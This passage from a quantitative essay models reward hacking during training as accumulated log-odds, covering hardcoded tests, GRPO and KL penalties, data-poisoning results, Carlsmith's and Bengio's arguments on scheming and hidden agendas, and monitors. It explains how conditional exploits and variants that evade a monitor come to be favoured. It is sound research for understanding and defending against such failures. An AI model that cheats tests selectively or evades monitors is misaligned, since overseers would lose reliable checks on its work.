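However, this assumes that one rule covers all the flawed tests. If their wrong values share no feature the model could detect, the exploit has to list them individually, and each entry adds to D. Singling out one task among a million takes 20 bits, and that entry doesn't help with the next flawed test.

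Pooling the variants of an exploit also lowers the deficit, by log2 M bits for M equal ones. For unequal variants the combined deficit is

−log2(2^(−D₁) + 2^(−D₂) + …)

Three cheats at 30, 31 and 35 bits combine to 29.4 bits, so a few variants make little difference. The intended solution also has variants, such as different correct patches for one bug, so only the ratio of the two variant counts matters. Subtracting log2 M corrects description lengths, but it would count the variants twice in estimates from parameter shares or sampled frequencies, which already include every way of producing the behaviour.

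Pretraining can lower the deficit further. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect exactly for a simple kind of linear network. Among all solutions that fit the new data, fine-tuning reaches the one with the lowest total penalty, and features used in pretraining can have a smaller penalty. With some settings of the initial weights, pretraining makes no difference. If a language model was pretrained on many programs with hardcoded answers, that training has probably already removed most of the deficit for hardcoding. Researchers can also lower the deficit on purpose by first training a model on examples of an exploit.

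### When the exploit is simpler than the task

D can be negative. Redefining equality so that every comparison succeeds takes the same few lines however hard the programming problem is, while the intended solution needs whatever skill the problem demands. If the model lacks that skill but already knows the trick, training would have to teach the skill but only elicit the trick. The results on teaching and elicitation suggest this could favour the exploit by a wide margin, though those experiments did not compare exploits with intended solutions.

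Special-casing is different because it needs an entry for every test. If an entry takes 40 bits and a correct program takes 400, special-casing is shorter only when there are fewer than ten tests.

If D is negative, the tally starts above zero, which means the exploit starts ahead. The intended solution can overtake it only if the drift is negative. Suppose the exploit starts 10 bits ahead, q is 0.02, a is 0.5, and each clean episode lowers the tally by 0.02 bits. The drift is then −0.0096 bits per episode, and the intended solution catches up after about 1,040 episodes.

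### Ten extra bits of hidden agenda

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that their proposed "Scientist AI" would be safe. The system would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and would weigh many theories of the world by Bayes' rule. A theory might explain the data well and also contain a hidden agenda, but they argue that ten extra bits of agenda would cut its prior by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and that an elaborate agenda would need many more bits. Adding the agenda would also risk worsening the theory's predictions, so the theory would face a "double penalty".

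The factor of 1,024 is correct for a single agenda if each extra bit halves the prior. But there are 1,024 possible ten-bit additions. If one in eight were a working agenda, the 128 theories with those agendas would have a combined prior one-eighth that of the honest theory, a deficit of only 3 bits. The combined prior is low only if working agendas are rare among all additions of the same length. That is plausible for elaborate plans, but it doesn't follow from the length of one agenda.

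An agenda that never affects predictions on the training data neither gains nor loses from training, so it stays exactly 10 bits behind however long training continues. Bengio and colleagues expect that an agenda would make predictions less accurate, because planning would use computation that the system needs for them. With a penalty of 0.001 bits per example, 10,000 examples would double the deficit to 20 bits.

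Where the signal rewards the addition, the evidence favors the exploit. If each exploitable episode provides a bits of evidence, the exploit makes up ten bits in 10/a such episodes. When a is half a bit, that takes 20 exploitable episodes, or 1,000 total episodes if one in fifty is exploitable and clean episodes provide no evidence against the exploit.

Bengio and colleagues try to rule out such rewards by design. Their system, the Scientist AI, would fit a fixed dataset and get no reward for outcomes in the world. It would also treat a sentence in its data as "someone wrote X" rather than as evidence that X must be true, so false statements would not have to favour a deceptive theory. If this works, their argument is stronger for the Scientist AI than for a model that trains on flawed tests. They acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

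### Inferring priors from simplicity

The same premise can lead to the opposite conclusion. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses whether training would favour "schemers", models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. It recounts an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that simplicity could favour them. Many different goals could motivate scheming, so training could settle on a very simple one, whereas a model that pursues what its designers specified must have that particular goal. On this argument, the schemer's deficit would be negative.

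Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that has a hidden goal with one that has none. Hubinger's simplified analysis assumes that every model has a goal and the same machinery for pursuing it, so only the content of the goal differs. The sign of D therefore depends on whether goal-directed behaviour also lowers the prior of the intended solution. Carlsmith adds that scheming may need extra reasoning, for instance about when to defect, which Hubinger's comparison leaves out.

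Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but expects this to save only a tiny fraction of the model's parameters. A trillion-parameter model might use a million parameters to represent a concept such as honesty. A schemer needs to understand honesty anyway, so it saves only the parameters needed to make honesty its goal. If the model had 2^50 concepts, pointing to one would take about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

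A 50-bit deficit lowers the prior odds by a factor of about 10^15. If training draws from a prior that halves with each extra bit, this deficit is decisive until the evidence outweighs it, which takes 5,000 episodes at 0.01 bits each. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way. The explanation he finds most convincing is that training favours simple solutions because they leave more parameters free for other work, in which case 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matter.

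Some theory supports the idea that simpler functions have higher prior probability. The Levin bound says that a function's prior probability is at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Mingard and colleagues also found that simpler labellings were more probable, measuring complexity by how many inputs lay close to a point where the network's answer changed.

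Carlsmith doubts that the bound tells us much. Program length depends on the programming language, and the resulting constant could easily exceed a 30-bit difference between two solutions. The bound may also be nearly trivial, because under any distribution we can assign shorter codes to the more probable functions. Length would then follow from probability and could not be used to predict it. Carlsmith considers the experiments with practical measures of complexity more informative.

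Even if networks prefer simple functions, the preference may not extend to goals. A bias towards simplicity helps a network predict the world because many real patterns are simple, but the data contains no true goal for it to discover. If simplicity alone determined a model's goal, and maximising hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only on collecting gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because they don't account for the path that training takes.

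## How a reward gap becomes evidence per episode

The coding example also assumed that each flawed test gives the exploit half a bit of evidence. In supervised learning, where a network learns to predict labels, we can calculate this advantage from the two solutions' predictions. But a reward has no fixed value in bits, and some training algorithms discard the size of the reward gap.

### Labels and predicted probabilities

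Suppose a careless worker labels a photo collection and marks every animal on a sofa as a cat. The intended solution recognises the animal, while the exploit predicts what the worker would write. For a dog on a sofa with the label "cat", the exploit gives that label a probability of 0.95 and the intended solution gives it 0.05. These are the two likelihoods, so the advantage is

a = log2(0.95 / 0.05) = log2 19 = 4.25 bits

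Seven such photographs almost make up a 30-bit deficit.

The exploit's advantage depends on the probabilities that it and the intended solution give the wrong label. A probability can't exceed 1, so raising the exploit's from 0.95 to 1 would add only 0.07 bits. The intended solution's probability matters much more. If it were 0.3, the exploit would gain 1.7 bits, and if it were 0.001, the exploit would gain 9.9.

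The intended solution can therefore limit its losses by hedging. If there are two possible labels and 2% of examples are mislabeled, its best fixed hedge is to give its own answer a probability of 0.98. It then loses 5.6 bits on each wrong label and 0.03 bits on each right one, compared with an exploit that predicts every label with certainty. That averages 0.14 bits per example, so the exploit makes up 30 bits in about 210 examples.

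Here, the exploit does worse on clean episodes when it is less confident in the correct labels. Suppose the exploit gives wrong labels a probability of 0.95, the intended solution gives them 0.05, and the two don't differ on the remaining labels. The crossover then comes after about 350 examples. If the exploit gives correct labels 0.90 where the intended solution gives them 0.95, it loses 0.078 bits on each, and the crossover moves to about 3,500 examples.

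### From reward points to bits

Researchers usually treat a reward as evidence by making the likelihood proportional to exp(reward/T), where T is a constant called the temperature. The convention comes from "control as inference", which treats choosing good actions as a probability problem. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) credits earlier work, including Todorov's in 2008.

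Levine's construction adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to every time step, meaning "this step was optimal", and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward). If we then learn that every step was optimal, Bayes' rule in a predictable environment multiplies the prior probability of each sequence of actions by exp(total reward). The exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product of likelihoods, so rewards can be added directly when calculating log-odds.

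Since a probability can't exceed 1, the rewards must not be positive. Subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing the gap between two solutions. Using regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, does the same.

The likelihood ratio for one episode is exp(gap/T), which gives the conversion to bits:

a = reward gap / (T ln 2)

A reward gap of 0.35 at T = 1 gives 0.35/0.693, or about 0.5 bits, of evidence per episode, as in the coding example. The three-point gap on unsolved problems in *SimHack* would give 4.3 bits at the same temperature. Supervised learning is a special case in which T is 1 and the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the label, so exp(reward) is that probability.

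Suppose an exploit gains 3 points in one attempt out of ten and nothing otherwise. The average gap is 0.3, or 0.43 bits at T = 1. If we average the exponentiated reward instead, we get 1.54 bits, because the rare success dominates the average. Levine points out that this second calculation favours risky actions, as if the agent could partly control chance outcomes. His correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and leads back to the average reward, so 0.43 bits is the better figure here.

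### The temperature is an exchange rate

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving T, so the choice of T determines how much evidence a point of reward provides. With a gap of 0.35, the coding example's crossover comes after about 300 episodes at T = 0.1 and 30,000 at T = 10. Doubling the gap halves the number of episodes needed at any fixed T, but we can't calculate that number without knowing T.

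*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes control as inference as "computation, not statistical inference". *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes a stronger objection, that exponentiated reward is not a valid probability of being optimal and that the resulting posteriors can be arbitrarily poor. Turing's likelihoods described how often men with heart failure die in bed, but exp(0.35) isn't based on any such frequency, so T has to come from the training algorithm or from a fit to earlier runs.

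In practice, several settings play the role of T, including the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the learning rate, since larger steps move the log-odds further for the same reward. *SimHack* found that changing the learning rate or the number of attempts per prompt shifted the onset of cheating, even with the same starting model. Its simulator adds accumulated offsets to the initial logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant. This resembles the tally, but the simulator learns the size of the offsets from previous runs, so it doesn't need an assumed value of T.

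### A penalty for leaving a fixed reference model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse a common way of fine-tuning language models. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

The reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is how much more log-probability, in nats, the trained model gives its own outputs than the reference does, on average. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat.

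With only two behaviours, the best trade-off takes a few lines. Let p₀ be the reference model's probability of using the exploit on an exploitable episode, p the trained model's probability, and g the reward gap. Counting rewards from the intended solution's, the objective is

pg − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

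g − β[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] = 0

Hence the log-odds of the exploit rise by g/β nats, and

final odds = prior odds × exp(g/β)

Korbak and colleagues derive the general version, in which each output's final probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). They interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. The rule also covers an exploit that a model can write in many ways, if every version earns the same reward, because each version's probability then grows by the same factor.

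The result doesn't depend on the number of episodes. Training on twice as many similar episodes doubles both the total reward and the total penalty, so the best p stays the same. The exploit's odds rise as training approaches this optimum, then stop rising.

The exploit ends up ahead only if the reward gap g is greater than βD ln 2, which is about 20.8β for a 30-bit deficit. The table uses a gap of 0.35.

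| β | Evidence for the exploit | Exploit's final share on exploitable episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | about 1 in 760 million |
| 0.04 | 12.6 bits | about 1 in 170,000 |
| 0.02 | 25.2 bits | 3.6% |
| 0.01 | 50.5 bits | all but about 1 in 1.5 million |

The smaller values of β are realistic, although they come from systems with different reward scales. According to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the mathematical model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 0.04. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them. The outcome is very sensitive to β in this range, because the formula divides the reward gap by β and then exponentiates the result. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* found in its own runs that raising β to 0.04 made the model significantly worse.

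Many training runs don't have this protection. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes β = 0 as common on tasks with verifiable answers, and associates the penalty more with tasks where answers are hard to verify and reward hacking is a concern. As Korbak and colleagues note, the optimum without a penalty puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. At that optimum, any positive reward gap overcomes any prior deficit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about small positive β, where a reward advantage eventually outweighs closeness to the base model.

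The gap also has to be bounded. A pass/fail reward worth one point can supply at most 1/β nats, or 36 bits at β = 0.04. If flaws in a scoring model occasionally produce enormous rewards, some outputs may have gaps large enough to overcome any given low prior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are too common for the penalty to control.

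The required gap also depends on the direction of the divergence. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a penalty with the two models swapped, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead. Its bound implies that a gap of 2β is enough for even odds, however improbable the exploit was at first. The swapped penalty grows as the model gives up old behaviour, and halving the probability of that behaviour adds only ln 2 nats. The usual penalty also grows as a rare behaviour becomes common, so the gap it requires depends on the prior deficit.

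These formulas describe the optimum, which a network may be unable to represent and training may never reach. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why, in experiments, average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during fine-tuning on human preferences.

### Adding the gaps over episodes

The tally of log-odds describes a different kind of posterior. Its candidates are whole solutions, each with a fixed behaviour on every episode, so one choice of solution earns rewards throughout the run. After n episodes, a solution's posterior probability is proportional to

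prior probability × exp(total reward over the n episodes / T)

Dividing the exploit's expression by the intended solution's and taking base-2 logarithms gives

log-odds = −D + (sum of the reward gaps) / (T ln 2)

If the gap is g on a share q of the episodes and zero on the rest, the crossover point is n* = DT ln 2/(qg). This is finite for any positive gap, so the better-fitting exploit eventually overcomes its lower prior. For D = 30, T = 1, q = 0.02 and g = 0.35, n* is 2,970 episodes. The earlier figure of 3,000 came from rounding the advantage on each affected episode to half a bit.

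Both results come from the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but they weight the divergence differently. Fine-tuning with a fixed reference applies the weight β on every episode, whereas the posterior over whole solutions applies the weight T once for the entire run, because a solution is chosen only once. Spread over the exploitable episodes, T is equivalent to a β of T/(qn), which falls as training continues. After 3,000 episodes in the coding example, this equivalent β is 1/60, or about 0.017, the value at which a gap of 0.35 is just enough to overcome 30 bits.

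The next table compares the predictions for a 30-bit deficit. The middle column shows the predictions if training reaches its optimum at β = 0.04, and the right-hand column shows them for T = 1 and q = 0.02.

| Reward gap | Fixed reference: exploit's final log-odds | Posterior over solutions: crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −26.4 bits | 10,400 episodes |
| 0.35 | −17.4 bits | 2,970 episodes |
| 0.8 | −1.1 bits | 1,300 episodes |
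| 1 | +6.1 bits | 1,040 episodes |
| 3 | +78.2 bits | 350 episodes |

For reward gaps below 0.83, the first calculation predicts that the exploit never wins, while the second predicts only a delay. The share of exploitable episodes doesn't affect the first prediction, because the penalty and the reward gap both apply only in those episodes, but it does affect the second.

An exploit rate that rises early in training is compatible with both. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train long enough to see whether the log-odds level off, and whether they level off at a higher value when β is smaller.

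### Reference models that move

The limit on the exploit's odds holds only while the reference stays fixed. The training procedure in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference with the current model at the start of each iteration. If every iteration reached its optimum, each would add another g/β nats to the exploit's log-odds, so a reward gap too small for the exploit to overtake the intended solution in one iteration could be enough over several. With a gap of 0.35 and β = 0.04, the exploit would gain 12.6 bits per iteration and overtake the intended solution in the third.

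*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) proves a related result for a method that penalises distance from the current model. Under certain conditions, including a pass/fail reward and β of at least 2, each round's target raises the log-odds of success by at least ln(1 + 1/β) nats. At β = 2, this minimum is 0.58 bits. If the exploit were the only way to pass and each round reached its target, 52 rounds would be enough to raise its log-odds by 30 bits.

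Other arrangements fall in between. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) periodically moves the reference partway towards the latest model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, which changes the exchange rate as the model learns.

A target for the average divergence may do little to stop a rare conditional exploit. Raising an exploit from 30 bits behind to even odds adds about 9.7 nats of divergence on an exploitable episode. If one episode in fifty is exploitable and the model behaves as before on the others, the average over all episodes is only 0.19 nats.

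### When the algorithm erases the gap

So far, a larger reward gap has always meant more evidence. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used for the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), can break this link. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of attempts and scores each one relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. (This "advantage" is GRPO's own term for a rescaled reward, not the number of bits a.)

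Suppose one attempt out of 16 uses an exploit and earns g more than the other 15, which all score the same. The average is g/16 above the others' score, so the exploit is 15g/16 above the average. The standard deviation is g√15/16. Dividing the exploit's distance from the average by the standard deviation gives an advantage of √15, or about 3.87. Because g cancels, a gap of 0.01 points produces the same advantage as a gap of 100.

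Implementations vary slightly. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes GRPO as dividing by the unbiased standard deviation, which is a little larger, plus 0.000001. That gives 3.75, and the size of the gap matters only once it shrinks to about a millionth of a point. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference.

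Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The models earned 10 points for success and a small bonus when their predictions of the next observation improved. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus supplied most of the remaining difference between attempts, and GRPO scaled that difference up to full size. In runs with bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9, with no trend. All three runs collapsed, with success rates of 0% or 1%.

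In these collapses, the model typically settled into states that it could predict almost perfectly. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the bonus. Wang's algebra applies only while the bonus dominates the differences within a group. The runs also included a small penalty for invalid actions, so the coefficient sweep alone can't show whether GRPO was amplifying the bonus or the penalty. Wang attributes the collapse to the bonus because runs with only the penalty did not collapse.

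The gap still matters when a group contains other differences. For example, a group of 16 attempts might contain eight honest failures that score 0, seven honest passes that score 1, and one exploit that scores 1.35. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.53, so the gap of 0.35 between the exploit and an honest pass becomes 0.66. No single T describes such a run, because the standard deviation changes from prompt to prompt and as the model learns.

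The division can also weaken the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss, so the division rescales the reward but does not change β. If the exploit is the only source of reward differences in groups of 16, its effective gap is about 3.9 points while it is rare and about 2 points when half the attempts use it. At β = 0.04, a gap of 2 points corresponds to 72 bits. Without rescaling, a gap of 0.35 gave only 12.6 bits, so an exploit that the penalty would have kept 17 bits behind the intended solution could overtake it.

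*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for pass/fail rewards, the strength of a GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation, which is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split. The Dr. GRPO variant subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its update is proportional to the reward gap, so for a single exploit in 16 attempts, a gap of 0.01 has a hundredth of the effect of a gap of 1.

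Leaving out the division has costs and benefits of its own:

- **Noisy scores.** *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results with noisy scores from a reward model, but made little difference on mathematics with pass/fail rewards.
- **Several rewards at once.** In *GDPO* (2026), small models learned to call software tools with separate rewards for correctness and format. With the division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the correct format 76% of the time. Without it, the figure was 0%.
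- **Rewards already in nats.** *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) used the log-likelihood of an outcome as the reward, which needs no conversion. Dividing by the standard deviation pushed models towards overconfident predictions, while leaving it out kept the updates approximately unbiased.

GRPO makes no reward-driven update when all attempts in a group score the same, because each score equals the group average. If a share p of attempts passes, Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight would have identical scores on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. DAPO, the third method they compare, discards these groups and samples others.

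A reward gap has no effect, however large, until the model produces the exploit at least once. If only the exploit earns reward and it appears in one attempt out of a thousand, 98.4% of groups of 16 are silent. At 30 bits behind, it would appear in about one group in 67 million. Groups also become silent once every attempt uses the exploit, because the rewards are equal again. They then stop pushing the exploit's log-odds up, whereas in a posterior over whole solutions the log-odds would keep growing.

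## How often the exploit is possible

Suppose the coding model's training set has 1,000 tasks with a flawed test and 49,000 sound ones, and its engineers then add 100,000 more sound tasks. The share of flawed tasks drops from 2% to 0.67%, but the model still trains on all 1,000 of them. Whether the extra tasks hold back the exploit depends on c, the number of bits the exploit loses on each clean episode.

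### Number and share

After k exploitable episodes and m clean ones, the expected tally is −D + ka − mc. With D = 30 and a = 0.5, the 1,000 flawed tasks raise the exploit's tally from −30 to +470 bits. If c is 0, it stays there with or without the extra clean tasks. If c is 0.005, the original clean tasks lower it to +225, and the extra ones lower it by another 500 bits, to −275.

So when c is 0, only the number of exploitable episodes matters. The exploit catches up after D/a of them, 60 here, whether they make up half of all training or one episode in a million. Adding clean episodes delays the crossover, but they don't lower the exploit's log-odds.

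When c is above 0, each exploitable episode comes with (1 − q)/q clean ones on average, and the exploit loses c bits on each. It therefore needs

k* = D / [a − c(1 − q)/q]

exploitable episodes, which is the earlier crossover point n* multiplied by q. The exploit catches up only if the drift is positive, which sets a minimum share:

q > c/(a + c)

The table gives the number of exploitable episodes needed for D = 30 and a = 0.5.

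| Clean-episode cost c | Minimum share | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 75 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | never | 75 | 61 | 60 |
| 0.005 | 0.99% | never | 6,000 | 66 | 61 |
| 0.05 | 9.1% | never | never | 600 | 67 |

The number of exploitable episodes needed barely changes until the share gets close to the minimum. At ten times the minimum share, the exploit needs about 10% more exploitable episodes than it would if clean episodes didn't count against it. At twice the minimum, it needs about twice as many. In an experiment that stays well above the minimum, only the number of exploitable episodes would therefore seem to matter, even if clean episodes do count against the exploit. To detect a small c, researchers have to test very small shares.

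### A test with planted documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested shares far smaller than one in ten thousand. They studied data poisoning, in which someone plants text in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. In their main experiment, the model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, three times per setting, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents placed randomly in the data. Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

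At every model size, 250 documents were enough to produce the behaviour, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 500 documents, the behaviour appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models.

The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more clean data, so they might have offset an effect of dilution by learning faster. The researchers therefore also trained their two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the number of planted documents still mattered most. They found the same when fine-tuning an existing model with eight billion parameters on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

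For the drift to be positive when only 0.00016% of the text is planted, c must have been extremely small. A stretch of clean text must subtract less than about 1/600,000 of what an equal stretch of planted text adds to the hidden behaviour's tally. That is plausible, because the behaviour was designed to depend on a phrase that clean text almost never contains. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how an always-on exploit would fare.

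Some results don't fit a simple count of examples. When many planted documents fell into the same batch (the group of examples behind one update of the network), the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning it takes a certain number of successive updates, regardless of the number of examples. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened a second hidden behaviour, switching from English to German. With c at 0, a Bayesian tally would not have changed. Either clean data count slightly against the behaviour, or networks gradually lose behaviours they are no longer trained on.

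Diluting flawed tests with sound ones probably won't help much against a conditional exploit. A low flaw rate also doesn't make a large training set safe. If one task in fifty is flawed, a training set ten times larger has ten times as many flawed tasks, and the exploit crosses over at the same episode, with far more training left.

The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to exploits. The planted documents spelled out the behaviour word for word, as exploit examples mixed into fine-tuning data would, but a model that learns from rewards has to produce the exploit itself before it can be rewarded. Souly and colleagues also tested only a few narrow behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more documents. By the tally, they should, because a behaviour with a longer description has a larger deficit.

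### Always-on and conditional exploits

A model that special-cases inputs in every program it writes has an always-on exploit, which loses c bits on each clean episode. A conditional exploit avoids that cost but starts r bits further behind, because it has to recognise the flaw. After n episodes the tallies are

always-on: −D + n[qa − (1 − q)c]

conditional: −(D + r) + nqa

Subtracting one from the other, the conditional exploit is ahead when

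n(1 − q)c > r

The left side is the always-on exploit's total loss on clean episodes so far. It grows with each clean episode, while r counts against the conditional exploit only once, so a long enough run favours the conditional exploit however small c is. This takes r/c clean episodes, regardless of the number of flawed tests.

Suppose recognition takes 20 bits and c is 0.005. The conditional exploit moves ahead of the always-on one after 4,000 clean episodes, around episode 4,080, when both are still about 9 bits behind the intended solution. The conditional exploit catches up with the intended solution at episode 5,000. The always-on exploit never leads, because it would have needed about 5,900 episodes to catch up.

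When c is 0.001, the order changes. The always-on exploit overtakes the intended solution at about episode 3,330, and the conditional exploit overtakes the always-on one at about episode 20,400. If training followed these odds, someone who checked only tasks with sound tests would see special-casing appear and later disappear, but the model would still cheat wherever a test was flawed.

The always-on exploit is the first to overtake the intended solution if

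(1 − q)c / (qa) < r / (D + r)

The left side is the fraction of the exploit's gains that clean episodes cancel. The right side is the fraction of the conditional exploit's deficit that comes from recognising the flaw, here 20 bits out of 50, or 40%. The order differs because clean episodes cancel 49% of the gains when c is 0.005, which is above 40%, and about 10% when c is 0.001, which is below it.

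An exploit can catch up even if it recognises flawed tests imperfectly. If c is 0.02, the always-on exploit has negative drift, so on average it falls further behind. An exploit that recognises 80% of flawed tests and wrongly cheats on 10% of sound ones has a drift of +0.006 bits per episode, so it overcomes a 50-bit deficit after about 8,300 episodes.

Clean data therefore affect which form of the exploit training favours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of planted and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. They found that the number of planted examples, not their share, determined whether a model learned a triggered behaviour, while clean examples kept the behaviour tied to its trigger. In the example with 1,000 flawed tasks, adding 100,000 sound tasks leaves the always-on exploit at −275 bits, but the conditional exploit, which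 starts at −50 bits, still ends at +450.

### Catching some of the exploits

Engineers can also add a cost on the exploitable episodes themselves by having a monitor review the programs. Suppose the monitor catches a share s of exploit uses, and that a caught exploit loses b bits where an uncaught one gains a. The average change on an exploitable episode is

(1 − s)a − sb = a − s(a + b)

This changes sign at

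s = a/(a + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = 2, the threshold is 0.2, so a monitor that catches more than one exploit in five gives the exploit a negative drift. A weaker monitor only delays the crossover. If it catches 10%, the advantage falls to 0.25 bits and the crossover moves from 3,000 episodes to 6,000. At 19%, the crossover moves to 60,000.

Raising the penalty lowers the threshold, to 4.8% for b = 10 and about 1% for b = 50. Rarer checks can then make the drift negative, but the result of any one run depends heavily on chance. If the monitor catches 2% of exploits and each catch lowers the exploit's log-odds by 50 bits, the drift is clearly negative. Yet about 30% of runs would get through their first 60 exploitable episodes without a catch, and by then the exploit has reached even odds. The next catch would push it far back down, but the run might end first. Some training methods also limit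 the effect of a larger penalty. GRPO, for example, rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

False alarms raise the share of exploits the monitor has to catch to stop the drift. If the monitor also penalises 5% of honest programs, the intended solution loses 0.1 bits per exploitable episode on average, and that share rises to 24%.

Suppose a variant of the exploit always evades the monitor but takes 20 extra bits to describe. It starts 50 bits behind and gains the full half bit each time the exploit is possible, so it crosses over at episode 5,000 no matter how many ordinary cheats the monitor catches. As with penalties on clean episodes, the monitor removes the crude exploit and leaves the one that cheats selectively. A better monitor can still help if it makes evasion more complicated, because that increases the deficit, but each extra bit delays the crossover by only 100 episodes.

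### Rare examples that favour the intended solution

The same arithmetic applies when the intended solution has the lower prior. In several experiments from 2020 to 2022, a simpler rule fitted almost all the training data as well as the intended rule did, and researchers added a few examples that contradicted the simpler rule. These examples correspond to exploitable episodes, except that they favour the intended solution. The two rules score the same on the rest of the data, so c is close to 0.

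In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward for touching the coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end, going right earned as much reward as seeking the coin, and the agents learned to go right. In levels with the coin somewhere else, they generally ignored it and ran to the end.

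The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and randomising more levels helped more. So the preference for going right was strong enough to decide the outcome when the data didn't distinguish the rules, but randomising the coin in a small share of levels could largely overcome it.

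An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway, so measuring this preference takes some care. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins at the end of the level got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 randomised levels. That was only 3.63% above the baseline, and the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

It also matters how strongly each example contradicts the rival rule. If the coin is only slightly out of place, going right will usually still reach it, so the level provides little evidence. In mazes with cheese near one corner, Langosco's agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. But coins may not have to move far. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed them at random within the rightmost fifth of each level, and the trained agent could then find coins anywhere.

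Language models make it easier to count the examples. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 sentence-classification tasks, each with a grammatical rule and a superficial rule that gave the same labels. In one task, the grammatical rule was whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the superficial rule was whether the sentence contained "the". They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, pretrained on different amounts of text. In some runs they used what they called inoculation, replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule.

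In a training set of 10,000 examples, those rates come to 10, 30 and 100 examples. The table shows where the models switched to the grammatical rules, with all the tasks taken together.

| Words seen in pretraining | Contradicting examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion | already partly switched with none |

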